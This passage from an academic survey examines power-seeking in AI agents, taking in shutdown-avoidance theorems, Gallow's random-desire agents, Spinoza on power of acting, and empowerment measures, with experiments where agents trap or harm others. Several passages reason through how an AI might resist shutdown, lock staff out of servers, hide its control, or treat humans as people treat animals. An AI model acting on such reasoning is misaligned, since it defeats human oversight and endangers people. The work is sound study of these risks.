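Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. From there it cannot return to any state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training doesn't limit the rewards of states it never visited, so swapping those rewards between states gives a reward function that still fits the training.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can revisit some other states. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be higher than that of any such state the agent can visit often enough. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so it does better by staying on. If there are n of these states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore avoid shutdown, which is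 90% when n is 9.

The proof requires a high discount factor and rewards that are never negative. Negative rewards could reverse the result. For example, an agent that loses a point for every step it stays on, and has nothing left to gain, does best to shut down at once.

Collecting the shutdown reward only once also puts shutdown at a disadvantage. Suppose the agent can shut down or step into any of three rooms and stay there, with γ at 0.9 and all four rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying in a room is worth ten times as much as collecting its reward once. The agent therefore prefers shutdown only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the largest of the other three, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening. In Turner and colleagues' model, where the agent keeps collecting the shutdown reward forever, the chance would be close to one in four.

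Krakovna and Kramar's most questionable assumption is that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the set. This would make all its preferences in new situations random, not only its preferences about shutdown. An agent trained to clear logs on 1,000 servers would then have random preferences about what to do on the next one. But trained agents often make sensible choices in new situations. Even the agent's mistake in CoinRun was systematic, because it went to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

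Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among their simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax it. They answer the complaint that the theorems leave out training, but not Thorstad's question of whether the agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. If a log-clearing agent learns to want clean disks, whether it resists shutdown depends on how that goal extends to new situations, which can't be determined by counting unvisited states.

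### Training that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli answer a different criticism, that real agents are never optimal, by requiring only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable. When they apply this to training, the retargetable procedure is the training process rather than the agent it produces, whose power-seeking is in question.

The same theorem applies to choices that have nothing to do with power. One example uses five possible first moves in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*: down, left, right, up and jump. Suppose a program picks the move with the highest reward. The arrangements of rewards that lead it to choose another move outnumber those that lead it to choose "down" by at least four to one, but this does not mean the program has an aversion to going down.

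Developers can also use a retargetable training process, one that responds well to its settings, to produce agents that accept shutdown as well as agents that don't. Turner and Tadepalli's result is a good reason to choose the settings carefully. To forecast agents' behavior from it, we would also need to know which settings developers will choose and how accurately training will carry them out.

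### An agent with random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how much the agent desires it. The numbers are independent and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to be above that value as below it. The agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value, given its own beliefs and desires.

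When an agent has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone. The chances differ when there are more options or when one choice leads to another, and Gallow finds three tendencies in these cases.

The agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain outcome is worth the number drawn for that outcome, which might be very high or very low. An option that could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes is worth the average of four numbers, and if the numbers follow a normal distribution, the average varies only half as much. The agent chooses the option with the highest value, and a middling value is rarely the highest. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33%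 and 29%, compared with 33% each if there were no tendency. He also proves that in any three-way choice where the agent can care about which option it takes, each option has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

This tendency has no clear connection with power. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, since it can't know what it will choose afterwards.

The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. Gallow shows that the chance of keeping them is above 50%, even if the agent also cares about the change itself. When all the values come from the same distribution, the chance is two thirds, because keeping its desires gives the agent the better of two draws, while changing them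 gives it only one.

Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions but doesn't say how many. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow can accept this, since he claims only that random desires favour goal preservation more often than not in many decisions.

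Finally, the agent tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. For example, it might be able to take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose from tomorrow's prizes. If there are ten prizes in all and the agent values them independently, today's has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent waits with 90% probability. This is potentially the strongest of the three tendencies, and the closest to what Turner and colleagues found.

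But an agent may endanger itself to get more choices. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices. A monitor that treated every gain in future options as self-preservation would misclassify playing Russian roulette as self-preservation.

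Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, technology or intelligence. Such a tendency might still arise, because many different plans could begin in the same way. If nine of an agent's ten possible plans started with building better tools, it would probably build the tools, even though any two plans were equally likely to be preferred. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that the number of such plans would make that first step more likely, but said that they might also leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

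Gallow's assumption of independence is harder to defend. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π will value two worlds about equally if they contain the same number of calculated digits, and it will prefer almost any world with more. More computers would help it in nearly every situation. The agent with the milk also has structured desires, but it has no use for more computers. So Gallow shows that a general appetite for resources doesn't follow from ignorance about an agent's desires, though some structured desires could produce one.

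### From a ranking to a choice

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* accepts that power-seeking is instrumentally convergent but argues that this often fails to predict behaviour, because in many situations no option offers more power than another in the relevant sense. For example, one password might open the mail server and another the payroll system. Neither lets the agent do everything the other does, and which is more useful depends on the agent's goal. An empowerment score could still rank one higher, say 6 bits to 5, but only because it gives access to more distinguishable states.

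According to the paper, convergence should predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because such power would include almost everything the alternatives offer. Few of an agent's decisions on a company's server involve such a chance.

Even where the ranking is clear, the same gain in capacity can lead to different choices. Suppose the administrator password would let an agent finish two extra jobs over the next year, each worth 1, and fetching it from the backup would take time worth 0.1. An agent that values only finished jobs would gain 1.9, so it opens the backup. An agent that will be switched off after today's job would lose 0.1, so it doesn't. A third agent will run all year but counts breaking an access rule as a loss of 3, so it doesn't open the backup either. A measure of what the password makes possible on that machine gives all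 three agents the same score.

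## The case that power over others is not power of acting

In his *Political Treatise*, left unfinished at his death in 1677, Spinoza seems to say that a state can have too much power. He writes that professional soldiers, used to cold and hunger, look down on citizen soldiers, who couldn't storm a city or win an open battle. Spinoza accepts that citizens fight less well but doesn't count this against them. The most stable state, he writes in chapter 7, has "enough power to defend its own possessions" but not enough to go after those of other states.

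Melamed finds this puzzling because the *Ethics* seems to treat every increase in our power of acting as good. He points out that Spinoza treats the army's weakness itself as an advantage, rather than as a drawback worth accepting to avoid mercenaries, whom a ruler can easily turn against the citizens.

Spinoza only hints at his reason, saying that such a state tries hard to avoid war. Melamed adds that a much weaker neighbour tempts any sovereign. A perfectly rational sovereign would see that conquest loses more than it gains, but Spinoza is designing constitutions for people who follow their passions at least as often as their reason, so denying them the means of conquest is safer than relying on their restraint. Machiavelli considered and rejected a similar policy because he thought nobody could get the balance so exact.

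### Four ways to remove the contradiction

Melamed considers four solutions. One is that Spinoza is distinguishing two abilities, not two amounts of power. The Latin sentence doesn't contain the word *potentia*, and it could mean that the state can defend itself but cannot attack. Melamed replies that a state able to seize other countries' land can clearly defend its own, so these are degrees of one ability. But a state that can attack can't always defend itself, since a fleet built for invasion may be little use against a siege at home. Even if the abilities were separate, the puzzle would remain, because a state that gained the ability to attack would still seem to have more power than before.

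Another solution is to accept that Spinoza contradicted himself, but Melamed keeps this as a last resort. Spinoza worked hard to remove inconsistencies from his system, and both books represent his thinking near the end of his life, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind.

Spinoza might also be using "power" in two senses, military strength and overall security. A state could then have too much military strength but never too much overall security. Melamed thinks this is close to the truth but finds no text in which Spinoza consciously draws the distinction. This reading also makes it true by definition that power in the second sense is beneficial.

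Melamed's preferred solution starts from the wording of the *Ethics*, where Spinoza says people strive to increase their power *of acting*, not power in general. For Spinoza, to act is to be an adequate cause. Melamed therefore takes power of acting to be causal self-sufficiency, or how far a thing's own nature explains what happens in it and around it. A conquering state makes the conquered people hate it, so it needs spies, prisons, military courts and paid collaborators, and a revolt can wreck its economy. The state has more land, but more of what happens to it now depends on the people it rules, so its power of acting may have fallen.

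Outside causes can also increase a thing's power of acting, which might seem to conflict with this reading. Melamed answers that no finite thing can be free of outside causes, but a thing's own nature can still explain more or less of its condition.

This solution explains why conquest can weaken a state, but not why the mere ability to conquer would weaken it. A strong state that conquered no one would have no hostile province to police. To explain why Spinoza wants the state to lack that ability, Melamed still needs his earlier point about temptation, which makes excess strength dangerous mainly to a sovereign who can't be trusted not to use it.

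### When domination is cheap

Melamed's argument depends on the cost of controlling people. Suppose a state with resources worth 100 a year seizes a province that yields another 30. The state ends up with 90 if the garrison costs 40, but 125 if it costs 5. Melamed says only that conquest is very likely to cause serious trouble in the long run, and a conqueror with obedient subjects or cheap police might avoid it.

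In a passage Melamed quotes from chapter 3 of the *Political Treatise*, Spinoza says that a commonwealth loses power to the extent that it gives many people reason to conspire against it. He also says there that a state can guard against attack in ways a lone man can't, because a man has to sleep every day, often falls ill and eventually grows old.

Spinoza's reasons suggest that some AI agents could dominate people with less effort than a human ruler could. An agent that can run many copies of itself could read everyone's messages around the clock. It could also conceal how much it controlled, so fewer people would realise they had anything to conspire against.

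Low costs alone wouldn't make such an agent self-sufficient. Suppose it locks the staff out of a company's servers. It still needs someone to pay the electricity bill and replace broken disks. It needed those people before the lockout too, but now they have a reason to shut it down, so gaining control of the machines has made its survival less secure.

An agent that could generate its own electricity and repair its own machines wouldn't have this problem. It could become more self-sufficient by pushing aside people who might interfere. Melamed's reading therefore gives an agent a reason not to rule the people it needs, but no reason to spare anyone else. This matches Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about when an agent would trade rather than use force.

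Spinoza's advice to rulers has the same limit. Grey reports in *Power* that Spinoza tells rulers they must consult the common good to keep their sovereignty. Grey stresses that this restriction comes from the state's interest in its own survival, not from morality or justice. A ruler whose survival didn't depend on the subjects would have no such reason to consult their good.

### What reasonable people gain from one another

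In Part 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza gives a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the effort of policing. He says in 4p18s that nothing is more useful to a human being than another human being, and that when two individuals with entirely the same nature join, they form one that is twice as powerful as either. He adds, in a sentence that Grey quotes, that people could wish for nothing better than to agree so fully that they formed "as it were, one mind and one body".

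This is one of the few places where Spinoza gives a number for power. The number compares a pair with one of its members, so it provides no unit for comparing, say, a person with a horse.

In 4p35, Spinoza argues that people always agree in nature only insofar as they live by reason. What follows from reason follows from the nature they share, so whatever is good for that nature is good for each of them. He infers that nothing in the world is more useful to a person than someone else who lives by reason. In 4p36, he argues that the highest good of people who seek virtue is to know God, and that everyone can enjoy this good equally. He concludes in 4p37 that such people want for others the same good they want for themselves.

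Bagby (2025), in *Spinoza on the Nature of God*, develops this into a general account of power. On his reading, people believe power is scarce because they misunderstand it, so they try to take it from others. Virtue and knowledge grow stronger as more people share them. Bagby treats violence and oppression as symptoms of confused ideas and passive affects, not as expressions of power.

The account works well for knowledge, because someone who teaches a friend to read music keeps the skill and gains someone to play duets with. It works less well for coal, because two towns can't burn the same tonne. In 4p36, Spinoza says only that the highest good is open to everyone, which doesn't settle how two reasonable towns should divide the coal if they need more than there is.

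### Beings that do not agree in nature

In the first note to 4p37, Spinoza limits the argument for cooperation. He says that reason teaches people to unite with other people, but not with animals or anything else whose nature differs from human nature. He doesn't deny that animals have feelings, but he holds that people may use them as they please, because animals don't agree with people in nature and have different affects.

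Spinoza never discussed AI agents, so applying his argument to them is an inference. If an agent's nature differs from ours as much as an animal's does, then 4p35 to 4p37 give neither people nor the agent a reason to share their good with the other. In the same note, Spinoza says that animals have the same right against us as we have against them, except that ours is far greater because we have more power. An agent much more powerful than people could use that reasoning to justify treating people as people treat animals.

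It is unclear whether such an agent would agree with us in nature. 4p35 links agreement to reason, so an agent that reasoned well might qualify. But the proof refers to *human* nature insofar as reason defines it, and Spinoza excludes animals partly because of their affects. A language model has learned much of what people think from their writing, but it doesn't have a human body, and Spinoza takes the human mind to be the idea of the human body.

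Even an agent that shared our nature might gain little by cooperating with us. Spinoza's doubling applies to two equals. If power also added up between unequal partners, which he doesn't say, an agent with a power of 1,000 would gain only 0.1% by joining with a person with a power of 1.

### The same gain at different people's expense

Bales asks what would have to be true for the empowerment of AI systems to lead to the disempowerment of humans. The first does not guarantee the second, because an agent can gain capacity without anyone else losing it.

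Suppose an agent and a person each have a switch that controls a separate lamp. Both can see all the lamps, and each has an empowerment of 1 bit. If an electrician installs a third lamp with a switch for the agent, the agent has 2 bits and the person still has 1. If the agent instead takes over the person's switch, the agent has 2 bits and the person has 0. If the electrician installs an extra lamp and switch for each of them, they both have 2 bits. The agent's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 in all three cases, so measuring it alone can't show whether the gain reduced anyone else's empowerment, or whose.

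Empowerment doesn't measure how much the agent depends on others either. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) study influence in the opposite direction. They call it plasticity, meaning how much an agent's observations can influence the agent. Plasticity is closer than empowerment to the dependence Melamed describes, but it isn't the same. A doctor who changes the treatment after every test result is responding to the patient without being in the patient's power.

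### Lowering an opponent's empowerment

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a computer-controlled enemy for a simple dungeon game. They didn't program it to chase or kill the player. At each turn, it chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment.

Transfer empowerment is how much the enemy's actions could influence what the player perceives, and it gives the enemy a reason to stay within reach of the player. With these weights, an action that lowers the enemy's empowerment by 1 bit and the player's by 2 bits scores the same as one that raises the enemy's by 1 bit and leaves the player's unchanged. The enemy looked three steps ahead.

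In one experiment, the player and the enemy faced each other on a platform surrounded by lava, each with four health points. Injuries made actions less reliable, so a character with one point left succeeded in only a quarter of its actions. When the enemy could only move, it cornered the player. Once it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back.

The researchers then let the enemy heal the player as well. The enemy still pushed the player into the lava, but healed it just before it died and kept it too weak to get back to the platform. A living player gave the enemy something to control, which raised the enemy's empowerment, while the player's weakness kept the player's empowerment low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, the enemy let the player die.

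The enemy is in a better position than Melamed's conqueror because its captive can't resist and keeping the captive alive takes only an occasional turn. The captive raises the enemy's score, but by Melamed's standard the gain is doubtful, since the enemy now has to stay close and keep healing the captive to have this influence.

The experiments can't show how often an agent would hurt people while pursuing its own empowerment, because Guckelsberger and colleagues rewarded the enemy for lowering the player's empowerment. They also reported what happened in a few chosen scenes without measuring success rates, and the enemy's calculations assumed that the player moved at random. The experiments do show that an agent can find ways to harm an opponent without being taught them. The same formula led the enemy to use pushing, healing and, in another scene, switches that fired arrows at the player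 from a distance.

### Raising a person's empowerment

An assistant can instead try to increase a person's empowerment. This is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which cell the person was trying to reach.

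They compared this assistant with others that guessed the goal from the person's moves. When four blocks surrounded a person in the centre of the grid, an assistant choosing between two possible goals, one of them correct, succeeded every time, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 50% if the assistant considered every cell a possible goal, and was 55% if neither of its two candidates was the true goal. These assistants sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average.

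Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It wasn't given the flags' location, but it received a reward for successful landings. In one version, it also received a small bonus for keeping the craft easy to control. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts with that version and in 17% with the version that had no bonus.

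Calculating empowerment in real time would have been too slow, so the bonus measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random simulated flights. This is only a rough substitute, because random disturbances can also spread out the positions. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't. The copilot preserved the player's other options by preventing the player from landing.

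Counting options can also favour the wrong ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment may prefer controls with broad but irrelevant effects to ones that would let the person reach any goal they might have. Suppose an assistant can give a prisoner either a lamp with 1,000 colours or the key to the cell. If the key's only counted effect is whether the door is open or shut, the lamp provides about 10 bits of empowerment and the key 1 bit.

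*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reduces this problem by using effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually tends to do. The assistant tries to raise it in both the present state and later ones. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, maximising this quantity guarantees a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person usually chooses better options over worse ones, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The last assumption fails in *Lunar Lander*, where everyone wants to land rather than hover. The method worked better than earlier ones on a grid with obstacles, and it scaled to *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game.

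*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes an assistant that helps people write programs by completing only predictable text. For each training example, the researchers used the longest continuation whose probability under the original model was above a chosen threshold. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was 1 in 16.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that suggested at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Of these, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. The programmers may therefore have preferred it partly because it interrupted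 them less. The researchers didn't measure how much influence the programmers had over the finished program, so the study is better evidence that people like this kind of help than that it empowers them.

The researchers warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent. The mathematics would be much the same, differing mainly in whose actions went into the formula.

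### Bystanders who lose

These assistants each had one person to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its grid worlds, an assistant tries to increase one simulated person's empowerment while a second person pursues their own reward. The two people aren't competing, because their rewards are separate and both can stand on the goal square at once. The assistant doesn't know what either of them wants.

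In one layout, the assistant had to move a box to free the user from a corner. It pushed the box into a hallway, trapping the bystander, and left it there. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside. The bystander also lost out under three other ways of measuring the user's options.

In another world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do this more and more often during training. The assistant's reward had no term for the bystander. Freezing the bystander may have helped the user avoid them, since the two people couldn't walk through each other.

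Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and goal in the hallway world to make 110 versions. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box. The researchers designed the world with a narrow passage and started the user off in a trapped position, so the 96% doesn't estimate how often such harm would happen elsewhere. They say disempowerment requires some kind of bottleneck and doesn't occur in every layout.

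They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. They compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, and count how many more harmful trade-offs the trained one makes, giving less weight to later ones. If that count is η, each trade-off costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most ε, then the bystander's total loss is at least

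ηδ − ε.

If the bystander loses 0.4 bits in each of five extra trade-offs and gets back at most 1 bit, the net loss is at least 1 bit. The formula is useful for working out who lost out after someone has observed the assistant's choices. It can't forecast how many harmful choices an assistant will make, because η has to come from observation or another prediction.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. Whether that is a fault depends on what the assistant owes people it wasn't asked to help.

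### Adding up several people's power

Adding up people's empowerment can also conceal one person's loss. Two people with 3 bits each have the same total as two people with 5 bits and 1 bit, so an assistant that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the equal arrangement.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different total. They first replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would achieve it by trying, and reduce this if success would take a long time. They suggest squaring these numbers, adding them up and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone with an even chance of achieving each of the four has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring favours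 reliable success over a wider choice of gambles.

They then combine the scores of different people. If I₁, I₂ and so on are the individual scores, the total is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to the people with the least power. With ξ set to 1 for illustration, two people with 3 bits each have a total of 2, while people with 5 bits and 1 bit have a total of about 0.91. Moving power from the weaker person to the stronger one now lowers the score. If one person drops to 1 bit, the total stays below 1 no matter how powerful the other becomes, so no gain for the second person could make up for the loss.

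Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from stated principles about fairness and argue that it would give an AI system good reasons to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They analyse simplified situations and leave experiments to a companion paper. The calculation needs a model of how people behave when they pursue different goals, and an error in that model could make someone seem more powerful than they are.

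The total covers only humans, so an assistant that followed it could fence off a herd's route to water without lowering its score, unless the fence also got in the way of something a human might want.

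## Where the measures disagree

Even when nobody else stands to gain or lose, power of acting, empowerment, effective empowerment and POWER can give different results for the same agent. For example, an agent might be in a hall with four buttons, each of which opens a different door. It presses one button, goes through the door and stays in the room behind it. At first it doesn't know what is in any of the rooms, so it presses each button with equal probability.

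The agent can reach four distinguishable rooms, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its effective empowerment is also 2 bits, because it presses all four buttons equally often. If the rewards in the rooms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, its POWER is 4/5, the average of the largest of four such numbers. This is the value for an agent that always picks the best room, which this agent could do only by luck. Turner and colleagues also calculate POWER from the best policy an agent knows, which gives an agent that chooses at random a POWER of only 1/2.

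The verdicts on power of acting apply Spinoza's definitions to a kind of machine he never considered. The agent is at most a partial cause of a door's opening, because the wiring and the hinges also help explain it. His definitions give no number, but they suggest whether a change in the situation makes the agent's own nature explain more or less of what happens.

The table changes one thing at a time.

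| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | POWER | POWER, given what the agent knows | Power of acting (Spinoza's definitions applied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent presses all four buttons equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | Partial cause |
| It always presses the same button | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | No power unused; the level depends on why it presses |
| An operator names a button at random and the agent presses it | 2 bits | 2 bits, or 0 if the state includes the instruction | 0.8 | 0.5 | Lower |
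| It learns what is in each room | 2 bits | 0 bits, once it always picks the best room | 0.8 | 0.8 | Higher, if it understands what it has learned |
| It gains the ability to see a lamp that it can't control | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | Higher |

Neither empowerment nor ordinary POWER differs from row to row, because both depend on what the best choice of actions could achieve, and none of these changes affects what the buttons do.

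### Always pressing the same button

If the agent always presses the third button, an observer knows in advance which door will open, so the agent's effective empowerment is 0. Its empowerment is still 2 bits because it could have opened any of the four doors. Abel and colleagues quote Philippe Capdepuy, who calls empowerment "a potential quantity". This puts empowerment on the Aristotelian side of Viljanen's contrast, where a thing can have power it isn't using. On Viljanen's actualist reading of Spinoza, the agent uses all its power when it presses the third button, and the three closed doors add nothing to that power.

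Effective empowerment differs from the actualist's measure, although both concern what the agent really does. It is 0 for this agent, while the actualist holds that the agent is using everything it has. Effective empowerment measures how far differences in the agent's choices produce differences in the outcome, so a pump that runs without stopping for ten years has an effective empowerment of 0 bits even though it moves a great deal of water.

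Viljanen also describes power of acting in a way he thinks many scholars would accept, roughly as the ability to behave in many different ways and so have power over one's environment. On this description, an agent with four working buttons has more power of acting than an agent with one, whichever button it presses. This is much closer to empowerment, but it is in some tension with the claim that no power goes unused.

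### Taking orders

The agent's empowerment does not change when an operator names a button at random, because the formula does not include how the agent actually chooses its actions. Capdepuy accepted this, writing that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered."

For Spinoza, it matters a great deal who controls the agent. If the agent is following an operator's orders, an explanation of why the third door opened has to include the operator as well as the agent and the wiring. The agent is a partial cause whether or not it is following orders, but its own nature explains less of the result when it is.

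Effective empowerment depends on whether the researcher counts the instruction as part of the state. If the state excludes the instruction, the agent's presses vary and the doors vary with them, so the score is 2 bits. If the state includes it, the agent's choice in each state is certain, so the score is 0.

The boundary between the agent and its surroundings matters just as much. Instead of giving an order, the operator could disconnect three of the buttons. The same door would open either way, but disconnecting them would leave the agent with only one possible outcome, so its empowerment would be 0 and its POWER 1/2. An order that the agent never disobeys can constrain it just as tightly without changing either score.

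### Learning what the doors lead to

If the agent learns from a floor plan what is in each room, the buttons still do the same things, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits. Its ordinary POWER also stays at 4/5, because it is calculated as if the agent will choose the best room. Its POWER given what it knows rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If the plan showed only two rooms and the agent always took the better of those, it would rise only to 2/3.

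Turner and colleagues' example has five end states, two of them almost impossible to find. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. Turner and colleagues infer that a limited agent can gain power either by moving to a better position or by improving the policies it knows. An agent that read a server's documentation could gain a lot of power by improving its policies, without changing any files.

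Effective empowerment can fall as the agent learns. When the agent knows nothing, it presses the buttons at random and scores 2 bits. Once it knows which room it wants, it presses the same button every time and scores 0, although it is better at getting what it wants.

The fall disappears if a researcher gives the agent many goals and leaves the goal out of the state. The agent then presses different buttons for different goals, and its score can return to 2 bits. Song and colleagues give their agents varied goals in this way to produce varied behaviour, but don't use the goals in the calculation. Their measure can therefore rise with skill, even though a skilled agent with a single fixed goal might score zero.

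For Spinoza, gaining an adequate idea is itself an increase in power. Viljanen takes forming such ideas to be the ultimate aim of Spinoza's ethics, and controlling one's surroundings to be only a means to it. By that standard, an agent that works out from the plan why each corridor leads where it does gains more power than one that memorises a list of rooms. Yet both agents would then press the same button and have the same POWER.

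### Seeing more of the surroundings

Suppose the hall also contains a lamp that shows one of four colours at random, and someone gives the agent a camera that can tell the colours apart. The agent still presses buttons at random. It can't affect the lamp, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits even if the later state includes the colour.

Viljanen holds that, for Spinoza, a capacity to be affected in many ways corresponds to a great power of acting. On this reading, the camera adds to the agent's power even before the agent uses the images. But Spinoza was writing about living bodies, and it is unclear whether a camera affects a program in the relevant sense.

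Greater sensitivity does raise empowerment when it reveals the effects of the agent's own actions, because, as Salge and colleagues explain, empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. If the agent couldn't tell the third room from the fourth, it would have only three distinguishable outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A camera that distinguished the two rooms would raise this to 2 bits, but detecting a lamp, the weather or someone else's plans would not increase it.

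### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues measure plasticity, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, which empowerment leaves out. Mutual information can't separate the two directions of influence, because it has the same value whether the lamp controls the button or the button controls the lamp. They therefore start from directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990. It adds up, over each step of an exchange, how much the earlier signals on one side reduce uncertainty about the new signal on the other, given what has already happened. Abel and colleagues extend it to any two stretches of time, so a researcher can measure, for example, how much an agent's first week of observations influenced its second week of actions.

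While the agent ignores the lamp, its plasticity is 0. If it starts choosing which button to press by the lamp's colour, its plasticity is 2 bits. The agent that obeys the operator also has a plasticity of 2 bits, so plasticity reflects the effect of the orders on the agent, which empowerment does not.

Their first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, and the environment's plasticity equals the empowerment of the agent. In their model, the agent and the environment are both rules that give probabilities for the next signal based on everything that has happened so far. Swapping the names "agent" and "environment" turns the agent's observations into the environment's actions, so the result follows almost immediately from the definitions.

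They illustrate it with a game of poker. Bob observes Alice's moves, so her influence on him is both her empowerment and his plasticity. The more chips she has, the more bets she can make, and the more ways her play can affect his.

Their second result is that an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured over the same stretch of actions and observations, can't add up to more than the uncertainty in the actions or in the observations, whichever is smaller. If an agent and its environment exchange ten signals each, with four possibilities per signal, that limit is at most 20 bits. If the agent's observations account for 15 bits of its actions, its actions can have at most 5 bits of influence on its observations. In the extreme case where the agent only repeats random signals from the environment, all the influence runs from the environment to the agent.

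The theorem concerns the empowerment of an agent with a fixed way of behaving, which is closer to effective empowerment than to the maximum. The limit also applies only within a single pair of time periods, so an agent can spend the morning learning about a machine and the afternoon controlling it. Spinoza holds that it is good for a body both to affect other things in more ways and to be affected in more ways, but he doesn't say that it must do both at once, so the theorem doesn't contradict him.

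Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. If the lamp always went through its colours in the same order, the agent could follow it exactly and still score 0, because the colours could never have been different. They suggest that a version of the measure based on the agent's memory or internal state could avoid this, since a fixed sequence could look random to an agent that remembers only its last five observations. Such a version would also be closer to Spinoza, who counts being affected whether or not any action follows.

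But plasticity is the same whether an agent obeys a signal or uses it. Suppose the lamp's colour shows which of the four rooms has a fire, and an agent that wants to be warm presses the button matching the colour. This agent has 2 bits of plasticity, as does the obedient agent that presses the button the operator names. On Spinoza's definitions, the agent that wants to be warm is more active, because its own striving helps explain why it went to that room.

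### Two objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can misjudge how much control an agent has over its future. They object that a researcher has to choose a horizon, and that this choice takes no account of the agent's discount factor. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps.

An agent's empowerment can keep changing as the researcher looks further ahead. Suppose the agent starts on a landing with two side rooms. It has to move at every step, and each room leads only back to the landing. After one step it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After two steps it must be on the landing again, so its empowerment is 0. The value keeps alternating between 1 and 0 with each further step.

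In the same layout, POWER converges to 7/12, or about 0.58, as the discount factor approaches 1. An optimal agent spends half its time in the better room, worth 2/3 on average, and half on the landing, worth 1/2.

This objection is weaker against versions of empowerment with a random stopping time, because they combine odd and even horizons in a single score. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Song and colleagues' work both use such versions.

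Turner and colleagues also describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. In one such layout, the agent goes to one of two middle rooms and then to one of two end rooms, where it stays. In the separate version, the left middle room leads only to the left end room, and the right middle room only to the right one. In the crossed version, each middle room leads to both end rooms. In both versions, the agent can be in either middle room after one step and in either end room after two or more, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

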